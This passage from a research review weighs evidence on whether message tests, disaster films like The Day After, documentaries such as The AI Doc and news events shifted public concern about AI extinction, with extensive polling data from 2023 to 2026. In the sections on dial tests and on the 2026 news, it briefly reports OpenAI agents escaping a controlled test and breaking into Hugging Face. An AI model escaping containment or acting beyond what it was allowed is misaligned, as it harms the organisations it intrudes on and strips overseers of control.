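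Only about an hour passed between the surveys, so outside news is unlikely to explain the change. Politeness to a speaker who was still in the room may have influenced the answers, even in an anonymous poll. Forty people completed only the first survey, and if sceptics were more likely to leave early, the matched group would look more persuaded than the whole audience. The audience had also chosen to attend an event with an alarming title. Soares, who heads a research institute that warns about extinction, helped analyse the results.

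The question asked people to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, so the 70% is closer to a forecast of what would happen if nobody acts. To measure demand for policy, Kestin and Soares asked whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Agreement rose from 93% to 96%, and strong agreement from 73% to 85%. Because so many people already agreed, the event could create few new supporters.

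### Extinction, or jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that campaigners should stop leading with extinction. In October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans about 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked from each set the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, those about inequality and mental health did poorly, and those about extinction came last.

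This method ranks messages clearly because it forces people to choose, but it doesn't measure how well any message works. If a jobs message persuaded 12% of readers to sign a petition and an extinction message persuaded 11%, the jobs message could still win most comparisons. People may also be poor judges of what would influence them. In the petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the strategy that changed attitudes most produced the fewest signatures. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about demand for policy, since participants only predicted what they might do.

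Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said on a theme. One unpopular message, about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for mental health. Without it, that theme would have scored about zero, meaning that people chose its messages as best and worst almost equally often. A better-written message about extinction might likewise have raised that theme's score.

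Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for action on AI, and their co-authors work for a campaign agency and a think tank. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want it to rank last. But Seismic's earlier polling had already pointed to jobs and relationships, and the new survey supported a strategy the foundation had reason to favour.

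Trippenbach and colleagues explain the ranking with three psychological theories, but admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that any of the three applies to AI. One, terror management theory, holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing views and dismiss the message. Yet in experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, people who read about existential risk moved towards the message. Weapons of mass destruction also ranked above inequality, although they are a much stronger reminder of death. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute a surge in online searches about AI and suicide to parents' dread of losing a child, so the fear of death can evidently attract attention as well as repel it.

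People who reject the extinction message seldom give reasons that sound like avoidance. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analysed comments from Americans who disagreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 36% said other problems mattered more, often naming nuclear war or climate change, 23% did not believe AI would cause extinction, and 22% said it was not a threat yet. Some gave more than one reason. Those who said nuclear war mattered more were not avoiding the subject of mass death. However, people who avoid thinking about death may not know they are doing so, so these comments can't refute the theory.

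The next theory is that people underestimate exponential growth and so fail to see how quickly AI could become dangerous. This fits the answer that AI is not a threat yet. It suggests that telling people the danger is close would alarm them more, but an experiment on jobs casts doubt on that. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, Menon and Zhang ran a randomized experiment in March 2024 in which some Americans read that job-threatening AI would arrive soon and others read that it would arrive later. Those who expected it soon were not significantly more alarmed, and they did not demand new policies. AI has advanced a great deal since, so people might react differently now. The experiment shows that even a popular theme can leave people unmoved, but it does not show that jobs are a weak theme, because it varied only the timing.

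The last theory, that people respond to what they can relate to their own lives, does not easily explain why the messages about jobs and children succeeded, because the people most affected did not respond most. The strongest response to both themes came from people aged 65 and over with adult children, many of whom must have retired, and people without children ranked the messages about children second. Respondents may have been thinking of grandchildren or neighbours, but a theory that covers concern for almost anyone does not explain why messages about extinction did badly. The jobs theme had a further problem in focus groups, where people who worried about their work often thought retraining was their own responsibility and did not connect the issue with politics.

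A simpler explanation is that people find extinction less likely and less urgent than losing a job. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments rated existential outcomes as less likely than present harms, and the comments Rethink Priorities collected are mostly about how plausible extinction is and how much priority it deserves. If so, campaigners could improve the extinction message by giving people better reasons to believe it, whereas they could do little about a deep-seated fear of death.

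Trippenbach and colleagues still want to prevent catastrophe. They hope that anger about everyday harms will lead to laws that also help against larger ones, such as independent audits, testing before release and protection for whistleblowers. They accept that lawmakers could stop at narrower measures, such as age limits on chatbots. An audit of dangerous capabilities might help stop a terrorist from using AI to design a pathogen, but an age limit would not. The strategy therefore depends on what the resulting laws contain, which no message test has measured. It could also lead voters to demand policy without having accurate beliefs about the risks, and those who think the problem is chatbots harming children may lose interest once a law addresses that.

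Existing data could settle part of this dispute. Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned some people to read about existential risks and others to read about present harms, asked both groups to sign a petition for responsible AI development, and deposited their data in a public archive. Comparing the signatures in the two groups would be a much more direct test than asking people which message they prefer.

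### A real incident instead of an expert's warning

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) suggests that people will take the risk of AI catastrophe seriously if the argument for it starts with something that has already happened. Engagious, a firm that sells message testing, held focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women in July and August 2026. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial to show how they feel about each part.

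The July script supported its claims about catastrophic risk with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August script, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had not heard of. Many were horrified and no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering.

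The comparison is only suggestive, because Engagious spoke to different people each month and did not assign them to scripts at random. It also changed other parts of the script, for example by adding an admission that the danger sounds like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. The memo does not report the number of participants or any scores. Engagious also has a commercial interest in finding a message that works, because it advises clients on messaging.

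Still, the finding that the executives' warnings were weak matches the AI Impacts survey, in which expert opinion was the least effective argument. People may reasonably wonder why someone would build a thing they say could kill everyone, but they don't need to trust anyone's motives to take seriously a break-in that has already happened.

The incident made catastrophe more plausible to these participants, but it may not have made their beliefs more accurate. Agents breaking into a company is evidence that AI systems can cause harm nobody asked for, but it falls far short of showing that they could end humanity. After hearing about it, participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*, so some may have relied on fiction to get from the first conclusion to the second.

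Engagious also found that participants in July supported six specific policies, including government testing and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives liked particular measures better than "more regulation" in general. If support for specific policies holds more widely, campaigners don't need to convince people of the worst case to win their approval for safety laws. But people who fear a catastrophe might work harder for a law than those who merely approve of it.

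These results conflict less with the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues than the two strategies might suggest. Engagious's script began with jobs, harm to children and privacy, moved on to the break-in, and only then raised catastrophe. Trippenbach and colleagues tested short, standalone messages, nine months before the first focus groups. People may respond poorly to extinction as an opening topic but still be willing to consider it ten minutes into a conversation. A fair test would randomly assign people to hear the same script with the executives, with the incident or with neither, and then count how many contacted their representative.

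### Scenarios and films about AI

No published experiment appears to have used *AI 2027*, or any film about AI, as its treatment. *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes a pilot that comes closest to testing a scenario. Its author recruited 42 people from a chat channel connected with LessWrong, an online forum where many members worry about AI. About half read a description of a hypothetical crisis involving AI, and then all the participants estimated the chances of four kinds of cooperation between the United States and China. Those who had read it tended to think cooperation was more likely, with a combined p-value of 0.04.

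The scenario also asked readers to make a decision, and 38% of them, which would be eight of the 21, authorised a military strike. A frightening scenario may have made people more hopeful about diplomacy while a sizeable minority chose force. We can't infer much about the public from either result, because there were so few participants and all came from one unusual community. But the pilot illustrates how readers may take different lessons from the same scenario, and asking them how worried they are would not reveal this.

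Films are absent from the research, but they would be fairly easy to test because audiences already gather to watch them. Dartmouth's *AI’s Future Depends on Today’s Choices* (2026) describes a well-attended screening of a documentary that moves between hope and concern about AI, followed by a panel discussion. At such an event, the organisers could give a questionnaire to a random half of the audience before the film and to the other half afterwards. Nobody would answer the same question twice, and the difference between the two halves' answers would be a reasonable estimate of the film's immediate effect on people who chose to see it.

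## Audience studies of disaster films

The nearest evidence on how a film about AI catastrophe might affect its audience comes from films about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. Researchers have most closely studied *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, which the American network ABC broadcast on 20 November 1983. The Bulwark's *The Day My Father Scared America* (2023) puts the audience at 100 million, out of roughly 234 million Americans. Hardly any film today could reach so much of a country in one night, so if a single frightening story can change public opinion, this one should have.

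### The Day After

Both sides of the nuclear debate expected *The Day After* to change minds. In *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, Overpeck (2012) describes how campaigners for a nuclear freeze organised viewing parties to recruit supporters. The freeze was a proposed US–Soviet agreement to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Conservatives predicted that the film would cause public hysteria. The director, Nicholas Meyer, said he wanted to "clobber sixty million people over the head".

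Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, telephoned random samples of Americans on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, some before the film and some after it. The interval was so short that other news is unlikely to have affected the comparison. They found that the film did not transform people's views of nuclear arms or nuclear war, or start a new antinuclear movement. The one surprising change was a rally towards President Reagan, whose arms build-up the freeze campaigners opposed. The White House may have contributed to this. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, describes its plan to renew viewers' support for Reagan's policies, and his secretary of state defended them on ABC straight after the film.

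*Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed dozens of studies of the film, which had questioned national, local and student samples from minutes to months after the broadcast. None of the studies that asked about nuclear policy found a measurable effect on people's preferences. A 1970 study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had found the same pattern, with viewers becoming more anxious but not changing their views on policy.

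A film with "no measurable effect" on opinion may still have changed some minds. Suppose a pollster questions 500 people before a film and another 500 afterwards, and about 77% support a freeze each time. The margin of error on the change is about five percentage points. If the film had won over 3% of its viewers, or three million people, a poll of this size could easily have missed the change. The film's supporters, however, had hoped for a shift large enough to show up in any poll.

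According to Fiske, the film made people considerably more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and their own chances of surviving a nuclear war. This probably brought their beliefs closer to the science of the time, since Carl Sagan and other researchers argued that a real war would be worse than the one on screen. People also thought about nuclear war more often, though this effect faded after several weeks.

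Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed households two weeks before the film was broadcast and questioned the same respondents again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to them, but they had less hope of surviving one, less wish to survive one, and less confidence that their own political actions could help prevent one. They were still more likely to intend to take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. The loss of confidence is uncertain because Fiske's review, which drew on earlier reports by the same two researchers, found no effect on political efficacy.

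Many of these changes also appeared among people who hadn't watched. The invented figures below illustrate why this matters, using the share of people who often think about nuclear war.

| | Before the film | After the film | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers | 40% | 55% | +15 points |
| Non-viewers | 30% | 43% | +13 points |

A researcher who questioned people only after the film would find a 12-point gap between viewers and non-viewers, but 10 points of that gap existed beforehand, because people who already thought about nuclear war were keener to watch. A researcher who questioned only viewers, before and after, would attribute a 15-point change to the film, although non-viewers had changed almost as much. Subtracting the non-viewers' change from the viewers' leaves 2 points for watching the film. That figure could understate the film's whole influence, because non-viewers heard about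 it from newspapers and friends.

### Why opinions hardly moved

Much of the film's influence may have come from its publicity. Newspapers and magazines debated it for weeks, bootleg copies circulated, and medical organisations warned that it might cause psychological harm. *War of the Worlds Revisited* (Daniel, Wolff and Smith, 1987) reports that the Federal Emergency Management Agency took on extra staff in case viewers needed help. By the time the film began, many people already knew what it would show and which side wanted it to move them. The publicity also made the film's effects harder to study, because it had reached almost everyone who might have served as a comparison group.

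Many Americans were already worried about nuclear war before the film. In polls that Powell collected, the share who said they worried "a lot" was 51% in June 1983, 59% in September, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner, and 60% in December, after the film. The shooting apparently raised worry more than the film did, though differences this small between polls are partly chance. Most Americans also already agreed with the freeze campaigners. Support for a mutual freeze was 77%, according to Fiske, so fewer than a quarter of Americans were left to persuade.

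The film may have had more effect on priorities. In a poll that December, 18% of Americans chose a concern related to nuclear war as the country's most important problem, compared with an average of 9% in polls over the year. But 52% chose the economy. Powell's 9% average combines polls that worded the question differently, so the comparison is only rough.

Viewers also tended to interpret the film in line with their existing beliefs. Fiske argues that when an issue becomes salient, people react more extremely in the direction they already leaned. Overpeck describes two families who gave interviews about the film to a television news programme. The Bartons, who supported a nuclear freeze, thought it would shake people out of their complacency. The Levys, who favoured a strong nuclear deterrent, called it propaganda to make Americans disarm. ABC's 1987 series *Amerika*, which showed Soviet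 troops occupying the United States under a United Nations flag, came from the opposite political side and was no better at changing views. In a survey reported by the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987), 49% of respondents approved of the UN's work before the series and 50% afterwards.

*The Day After* also suggested no action for viewers to take. It ended with a written hope that nations would "find means to avert the fateful day". In the discussion that followed, the presenter Ted Koppel asked the secretary of state, George Shultz, whether ordinary citizens could do anything, and Shultz suggested supporting the president's policies. Campaigners had prepared an advertisement with a telephone number for people who wanted to help prevent nuclear war, but ABC refused to show it during the film or for 48 hours afterwards.

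Some psychologists expected the film to backfire. In *When Imagination Defies Television*, Steyaert (1985) predicted that viewers would become less inclined to work against nuclear war, because the film aroused fear without offering a clear way to remove the threat. Schofield and Pavelchak found that viewers instead became more inclined to do so, though fewer acted on those intentions. ABC reported about 1,000 calls to its switchboards, or one for every 100,000 viewers, and many of the people who contacted antinuclear groups only wanted information.

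Fiske also compared antinuclear activists with everyone else. The activists' opinions were only somewhat stronger than average, but they thought about nuclear war far more often and were much more confident that citizens could prevent it. If the film made viewers think about nuclear war more often for a few weeks but lowered their confidence or left it unchanged, that would help explain why so few became activists.

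### A precedent for films about AI

People who hope to influence the public with films about AI often cite *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the campaign group the Center for Humane Technology, opened a podcast about the 2026 documentary *The AI Doc* by calling *The Day After* the most watched television event in human history. In fact, the last episode of the comedy *M\*A\*S\*H* had a larger audience the same year, at nearly 106 million people. In an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Harris said that *The AI Doc* was "really inspired by the history" of *The Day After*. In WBUR's *The history of Hollywood and national security* (2026), the historian Julian Zelizer discusses both films as examples of how popular culture can create pressure for political change.

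Harris relies heavily on Reagan's reaction to the film, which is a separate matter from its effect on the public. Physicians for Social Responsibility's *Facing nuclear reality, 35 years after “The Day After”* (2018) credits the film with a major role in shaping American opinion about nuclear weapons, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has called it arguably the most effective public service announcement in history.

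The surveys support these claims only for awareness and for beliefs about what a nuclear war would do. They do not show that the film created demand for a new policy, and most of that demand existed before the broadcast. The Nation's *Freeze AI!* reports that about a million people marched for a freeze in New York just over two years after the proposal first appeared. The march took place in June 1982, 17 months before the broadcast. The movement had also won ballots covering about a third of the American electorate. David Craig, who has written about the film, told GBH's *Forty years after The Day After* (2023) that it caused only a "nominal shift" in a public that already favoured disarmament.

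Overpeck offers a better defence of the film. He accepts that it had little lasting effect on opinion, but argues that it drew ordinary people into a debate that officials and experts usually conducted without them. In Lawrence, Kansas, where much of the story is set, more than 500 people came to a candlelight vigil, and the mayor offered the town for a summit between Reagan and the Soviet leader. A few hundred new volunteers would not show up in a national opinion poll, but they could matter a great deal to a local campaign. Overpeck also points out that activists had organised many of these events around the film, so the film alone does not explain them.

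### The Day After Tomorrow

The 2004 blockbuster *The Day After Tomorrow*, which took its title from the nuclear film *The Day After*, is about global warming disrupting the Atlantic currents and causing storms that freeze much of the northern hemisphere within days. Climate scientists considered that speed impossible, so the film shows what can happen when a story exaggerates a real danger.

Anthony Leiserowitz's *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) surveyed 529 American adults a few weeks after the film's release, and 139 of them had seen it. About 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely to expect severe storms and flooded cities, and to say they would take steps such as buying a more fuel-efficient car.

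With so few viewers in the sample, the true gap could be anywhere from about 3 to 19 points. Some of it probably existed before anyone saw the film, because people who worry about the climate have more reason to see a film about it. Leiserowitz controlled for politics, age and other characteristics, but he could not control for how worried people already were because he had not surveyed them beforehand.

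Even if the film caused the whole gap, it would have had little effect on the country. Roughly a tenth of American adults saw it in the cinema, so a rise of 11 points among them would raise the national figure by

0.10 × 11 = 1.1 points

which an ordinary opinion poll could not detect.

Studies of European cinema-goers were less encouraging. In *Does tomorrow ever come?*, Thomas Lowe and colleagues (2006) compared British viewers' answers before and after the film. Afterwards, viewers were more concerned about climate change and more eager to act on it, but they thought it less likely to cause extreme events. They had trouble separating the science from the drama, and many did not know what action to take. In Germany, Fritz Reusswig and colleagues (2004) reported in *Double Impact* that cinema-goers were slightly less convinced after the film that climate change was likely.

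The American and European results may conflict less than they seem to, because a film can make someone more concerned about a danger even if they think the version on screen could never happen. The Europeans also answered soon after seeing the film, whereas the Americans had had weeks to forget which details had seemed absurd. The European comparisons were less open to the objection that worried people choose to see such films, because the people questioned beforehand had bought tickets too. But the results apply only to ticket-buyers, and someone who would never choose a climate film might react differently.

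A film in which an AI seizes every computer on Earth in an afternoon could also leave audiences more worried about AI but less able to believe in a catastrophe. Some participants in Ashkinaze and colleagues' writing experiments similarly rejected stories that seemed too extreme. Researchers who asked only about worry would miss the loss of belief and judge the film a success.

### An Inconvenient Truth

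Unlike both disaster films, *An Inconvenient Truth*, the 2006 documentary about Al Gore's lectures on climate change, made an explicit argument and ended with suggestions for what viewers could do. *The Al Gore Effect* (Jacobsen, 2011), an unusually good study of the film's effect on behaviour, examined purchases of voluntary carbon offsets, which are payments to projects that promise to cut emissions on the buyer's behalf. Grant Jacobsen compared American postal areas within ten miles of a showing with areas further away.

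In the two months after the film's release, offset purchases in areas near the cinemas rose by 50% relative to areas farther away. Very few people buy offsets, so the absolute increase was small. Jacobsen also found little evidence that people who had bought an offset because of the film bought another a year later.

Jacobsen compared two sets of areas rather than individuals, which avoided comparing keen viewers with indifferent non-viewers. But distributors don't choose cinemas at random, and they probably favoured places where people already cared about the climate. Jacobsen checked for this by looking at other periods, when purchases followed similar patterns in both sets of areas. The film is therefore a likely cause of the rise, although local news coverage and talks by campaigners may have contributed.

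Jessica Nolan (2010) surveyed cinema-goers and found that they knew more about global warming after watching the film and were more willing to reduce their emissions. In a second study, she found that this willingness did not necessarily lead to action in the following month. Buying an offset takes a few minutes online, so viewers may have done it before their enthusiasm faded.

### Horror films and the pandemic

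Audience studies can rarely test whether films prepare people for a disaster, because the disaster seldom follows. COVID-19 gave researchers a chance to do so. In *Pandemic practice* (2021), Coltan Scrivner and colleagues surveyed 310 people early in the pandemic about their taste in films and how they were coping. Fans of horror films reported less psychological distress. Fans of "prepper" genres, the researchers' term for films about zombies, alien invasions and the apocalypse, also reported less distress and felt better prepared.

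Scrivner and colleagues suggest that frightening fiction lets people practise coping with fear, and that stories of social collapse show them what to expect. Fans of zombie films, for example, have repeatedly watched shops empty and governments give confused instructions. This is one of the few findings about films that relates to people's ability to act.

But people choose their own films, and calm people may enjoy horror more. The researchers adjusted for several personality traits, which reduces this problem without removing it. They also found that people with more morbid curiosity, a lasting interest in unpleasant subjects, coped better in some respects. This trait could lead someone both to watch zombie films and to take an early interest in news of a new virus. Participants judged their own preparedness after the pandemic had begun, and nobody checked what supplies they had. Someone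 who has seen many disaster films may be more inclined to say that they saw the pandemic coming.

The pandemic was also a disaster that most people survived by following fairly simple advice at home. Any benefit from horror films might carry over to an AI-driven attack on power or banking, but not to extinction.

### Films about AI

The most relevant study of AI films concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked Americans what they thought of these weapons and which films about frightening armed machines they had seen. People who had seen more of these films were more opposed to the weapons. Some participants, chosen at random, answered the questions about films first, and this reminder strengthened opposition among those who had seen the most films.

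Young and Carpenter randomly assigned who was reminded of the films, but not who had watched them, so the experiment shows only that thinking about films can affect a fan's answer to the next question. The link between viewing and opposition to autonomous weapons may exist because people who distrust military technology enjoy watching it go wrong. But if most fans of *The Terminator* are technology enthusiasts who would otherwise have favoured these weapons, the films may have had a larger effect than the figures suggest.

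*The AI Doc*, which opened in American cinemas in March 2026, deals with AI risk much more directly. Its co-director Daniel Roher interviews the heads of leading AI companies and some of their critics, whose predictions range from disaster to utopia. WTOP News' *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI documentary* (2026) reports that Harris, who appears in the film, hopes it will do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* did for the climate.

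There are no published before-and-after surveys of *The AI Doc*'s audience, and no comparisons with people who didn't see it. Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Doc is Now on Netflix + All Major Streaming Platforms* (2026) announced in September that hundreds of millions of people could now watch the film conveniently, but that is the number of people with access, not the number who watched. The other evidence is anecdotal. In *Tristan Harris and Ted Tremper are WAKING UP Humanity to AI Extinction!*, a programme hosted by Shapira, the producer Ted Tremper recalled watching the film with his father, a viewer likely to favour it, who leaned forward, said "Wow" and, in Tremper's view, fully understood.

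The campaign around *The AI Doc* avoids one weakness of *The Day After* by giving viewers something to do. On its page for the film, the Center for Humane Technology asks "what now?" and offers a discussion guide, a list of proposed laws and a movement to join. The organisers could use Jacobsen's method to estimate how many people the film moved to act, by comparing sign-ups from areas near the cinemas that showed it in March with sign-ups from similar areas further away. They would need to keep counting for at least a year, because both the attention that followed *The Day After* and the offset purchases that followed *An Inconvenient Truth* proved short-lived. Liron Shapira, who hosted Tremper, similarly said that many people he talks to agree with warnings about AI and then walk away, and their concern "kind of dissipates".

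## Opinion polls on AI extinction from 2023 to 2026

Unlike audience studies, which cover only people who saw a film or lived near a cinema that showed it, national polls sample the whole population, so in principle they can pick up the combined effect of films, news and experts' warnings. But a poll can show a change only if the pollster has asked the same question before, and Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that most surveys about AI capture only a single moment.

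### The same question since 2023

YouGov (2023), a polling firm based in Britain, asked 20,810 American adults in April how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". About 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat, or 46% in all. The firm has repeated the question several times since.

| Date | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% |
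| November 2023 | 43% |
| Late 2024 | 36% |
| March 2025 | 37% |
| June 2025 | 43% |

Some of these changes may be noise. YouGov (2025) put the margin of error on its June poll of 1,112 people at about four points. If the March poll was equally precise, the margin on the change between them is

√(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7 points

so the rise from 37% to 43% is only just too large to put down to chance. The three-point fall during 2023 is also a borderline case, because YouGov (2023) questioned only 1,989 people that November. The dip in late 2024 and early 2025 is more certain, since two polls in a row came in nine or ten points below the first one. By June 2025 Americans were about as worried as they had been two years earlier.

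*AI 2027*, a written scenario from the AI Futures Project, came out in April 2025, during that year's rise. Its website drew almost a million visitors in its first few weeks. The United States has about 265 million adults, so even if every visitor had been an American who became worried as a result, the national figure would have risen by only 0.4 points. News coverage and podcasts spread the story further, but Americans were also becoming more negative about AI in general. According to YouGov, the share who expected it to have a negative effect on society rose from 40% to 47% over the same three months, and more people became very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology and the loss of human creativity. A story about extinction is unlikely to have caused all of these changes.

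Fear for jobs does not explain the rise either, since the share of workers who thought AI would reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

Gallup found a similar fall and rise in concern with a question that does not mention extinction. The share of Americans who believed that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026, according to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026). Worry about extinction may therefore rise and fall partly with how people feel about AI in general.

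### Liberals and conservatives

The largest change is that liberals have become more likely than conservatives to worry about AI ending the human race. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

One group can move the national figure without anyone else changing their mind. If liberals make up about a quarter of adults, a rise of 19 points among them adds

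0.25 × 19 ≈ 5 points

to the total. If moderates had stayed where they were in 2023, about half of all Americans would have been concerned in September 2026, only slightly more than in the first poll.

Part of the divide existed before that summer's news. In February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans told YouGov they were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Democrats had also become more worried about AI's impact on the environment. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* cites an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about it, up from about half in 2025. Some Democrats may have turned against AI because President Trump favours developing it rapidly.

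Democrats may also be more alarmed about public affairs in general while Republicans hold the White House. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that Democrats rated most election issues as more important than Republicans did.

Conservatives are sometimes the more worried group. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* describes a poll of 1,004 registered voters, taken around the time of YouGov's question about "a technology". In the poll, 52% of all respondents and 63% of very conservative voters were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The word "control" may remind conservatives of overbearing governments or companies in a way that talk of human extinction does not, but nobody has tested this.

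### The break-in and the warnings

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for developers. OpenAI's agents had escaped from a controlled test, and at first neither company knew what the agents had done.

In September a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared that AI could be on a path to wiping out humanity. Evan Hubinger, a scientist still at the company, repeated the warning and put the chance of this within ten years at more than 10%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's head, then wrote in favour of slowing AI development. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed that it was time to pace development.

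Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. On 15 September, Sanders and Trump's ally Steve Bannon headlined a forum in Washington where speakers called for a much tougher response to AI.

From 13 to 15 September, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico. About 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on a poll with YouGov, reported on 18 September that most Americans worried about AI acting on its own to harm people. In a Quinnipiac University poll later that month, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described growing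 worry after a week of warnings.

These polls show that many people were worried in September, but most of the polls cannot show how many had become worried because of the news. Two pollsters had asked comparable questions earlier in the year. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August. The September poll had a margin of error of three points. If August's had the same, the margin on the change is about 4.2 points, so the rise could be due to chance. The Quinnipiac University Poll found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March.

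So neither comparison clearly shows Americans turning against AI in September. But both questions were about AI's overall effects, and a person can become more afraid of extinction without expecting more trouble from AI in daily life. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a poll with *The Economist* on 18–21 September, in which 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious.

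### What could have moved opinion

Suppose that the three-point rise in the Reuters/Ipsos poll was real. The break-in, the researchers' warnings, the executives' calls to slow down, films and everything else in the news would each have contributed some unknown amount:

3 = break-in + warnings + executives + films + everything else

With one equation and five unknowns, a campaigner can credit whichever cause they like and the sum will still work.

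Most of the people in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of the break-in, so the disclosure alone had probably not reached much of the country by then. In mid-September, 69% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the news about major AI companies calling for a slowdown. This suggests that the insiders' warnings did more than the break-in to get the public's attention. But the warnings may have been convincing only because an AI system had recently broken into a company.

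The effect of stories on public opinion is just as hard to isolate. *The AI Doc* reached the main streaming services in September, the same month as the resignation and the warnings. People who had worried about Skynet for years may also have found it easier to believe the researchers. Pollsters could detect such effects only by asking people which films they had seen.

Liberals and conservatives had access to the same news, but over three years concern rose by 19 points among liberals and did not rise among conservatives. This makes it harder to explain the trend by events alone. The two groups may have followed different coverage or trusted different people to interpret it. The share of workers who worried about technology making their jobs obsolete also rose by seven points in a year, to 27%, according to *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026).

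Support for caution was also high before the September warnings. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported a December 2025 Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful AI development to rapid progress. In May 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that 77% considered it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. It would therefore be a mistake to credit the warnings with the large majorities for regulation that pollsters found afterwards.

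A pollster could separate some of the causes by running an experiment within a poll. The pollster would randomly split respondents into four equal groups, remind one about the break-in, one about the resignation and one about a film, and give the fourth no reminder. Comparing the groups would show which reminder raises concern most. It would not show how much each event originally affected concern, because most respondents have by now heard about several of them.

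### How the wording changes the answer

In polls from 2026, the share of Americans who fear an AI catastrophe ranges from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters. The lowest figure comes from a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026).

| What respondents said | Month in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
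| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | May–June | 27% |
| Concerned that a technology will end the human race | February–March | 41% |
| Extremely or very concerned that AI will take control of humans | February–March | 52% |
| AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity | September | 63% |
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | September | 73% |

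The questions behind the 27% and 73% figures differ too much for the table to show that fear nearly tripled in four months. The 27% consider extinction likely. The 73%, in the Quinnipiac University Poll, are at least somewhat concerned that something "could potentially" threaten survival, and someone who puts the chance at 1% could agree with that.

The word "concerned" is ambiguous in YouGov's question too. Some people will answer based on how likely they think extinction is and others based on how terrible it would be, so if two people both think the risk is 2%, one may say they are unconcerned and the other that they are very concerned. The question therefore measures awareness and worry, but it is little help in judging whether people's beliefs are accurate.

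Adding answers together can also produce a striking headline figure. The 63% in the Politico poll includes the 26% who chose "moderate" risk. The other 37% saw a significant risk or near-certainty. In each party, 17% of supporters called destruction almost certain, but 26% of 2024 Democratic voters saw a significant risk, compared with 17% of Republican voters.

Support for slowing AI depends on the answers a poll offers. In Public First's poll for Politico, people could choose between a pause and continued development, and 48% chose the pause while 31% chose to continue. Someone who wanted more caution but not a halt had no suitable option, and may have chosen to continue or said they didn't know. When Reuters/Ipsos asked whether slowing down would be good or bad, 55% said good and 13% said bad. The Quinnipiac University Poll offered four options for the pace of development. In that poll,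 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, so 77% favored some kind of restraint.

### Concern and priorities

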